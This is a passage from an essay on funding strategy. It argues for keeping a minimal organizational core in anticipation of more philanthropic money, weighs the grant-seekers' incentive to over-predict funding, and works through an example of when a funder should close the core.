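New money could also justify expansion. EA Funds is betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organizations to use it. AFFINE's organizers expected funding to become abundant by early 2027 at the latest, and one of their aims was to have people ready to start organizations by then. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* requests money for three organizers to follow up with participants and plan the next seminar, which would in effect fund a core. If these expectations are right, a core is worth more because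 re-expansion is likely and the wait for it short. But people who seek or distribute grants have incentives to expect more money, so a funder should count signed commitments instead of predictions.

Each signal needs a set amount of money and a person responsible for checking it. If a funder sees its signal but has already committed next year's budget, it will lose part of the time the core was supposed to save. The core's staff know the research best, but they would benefit from expansion, so someone else should make the final judgment.

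The plan should also include a closing date. In the first example, suppose three years have passed, the core has lost a fifth of its usefulness each year, and the chance of re-expansion is still 30%. If the funder expects to learn within another year whether the program will re-expand, paying $0.5 million more to save an average of $1.2 million looks worthwhile, because the first $1.5 million has already been spent. If the funder still doesn't know a year later and expects to wait one more year, another $0.5 million would save an average of $1 million. Each extra year would look worthwhile until the eighth, when the core would have cost $4 million and kept only 17% of its usefulness. A funder that planned to wait four years should therefore close the core after four years, unless something other than the passage of time has raised the chance of re-expansion.
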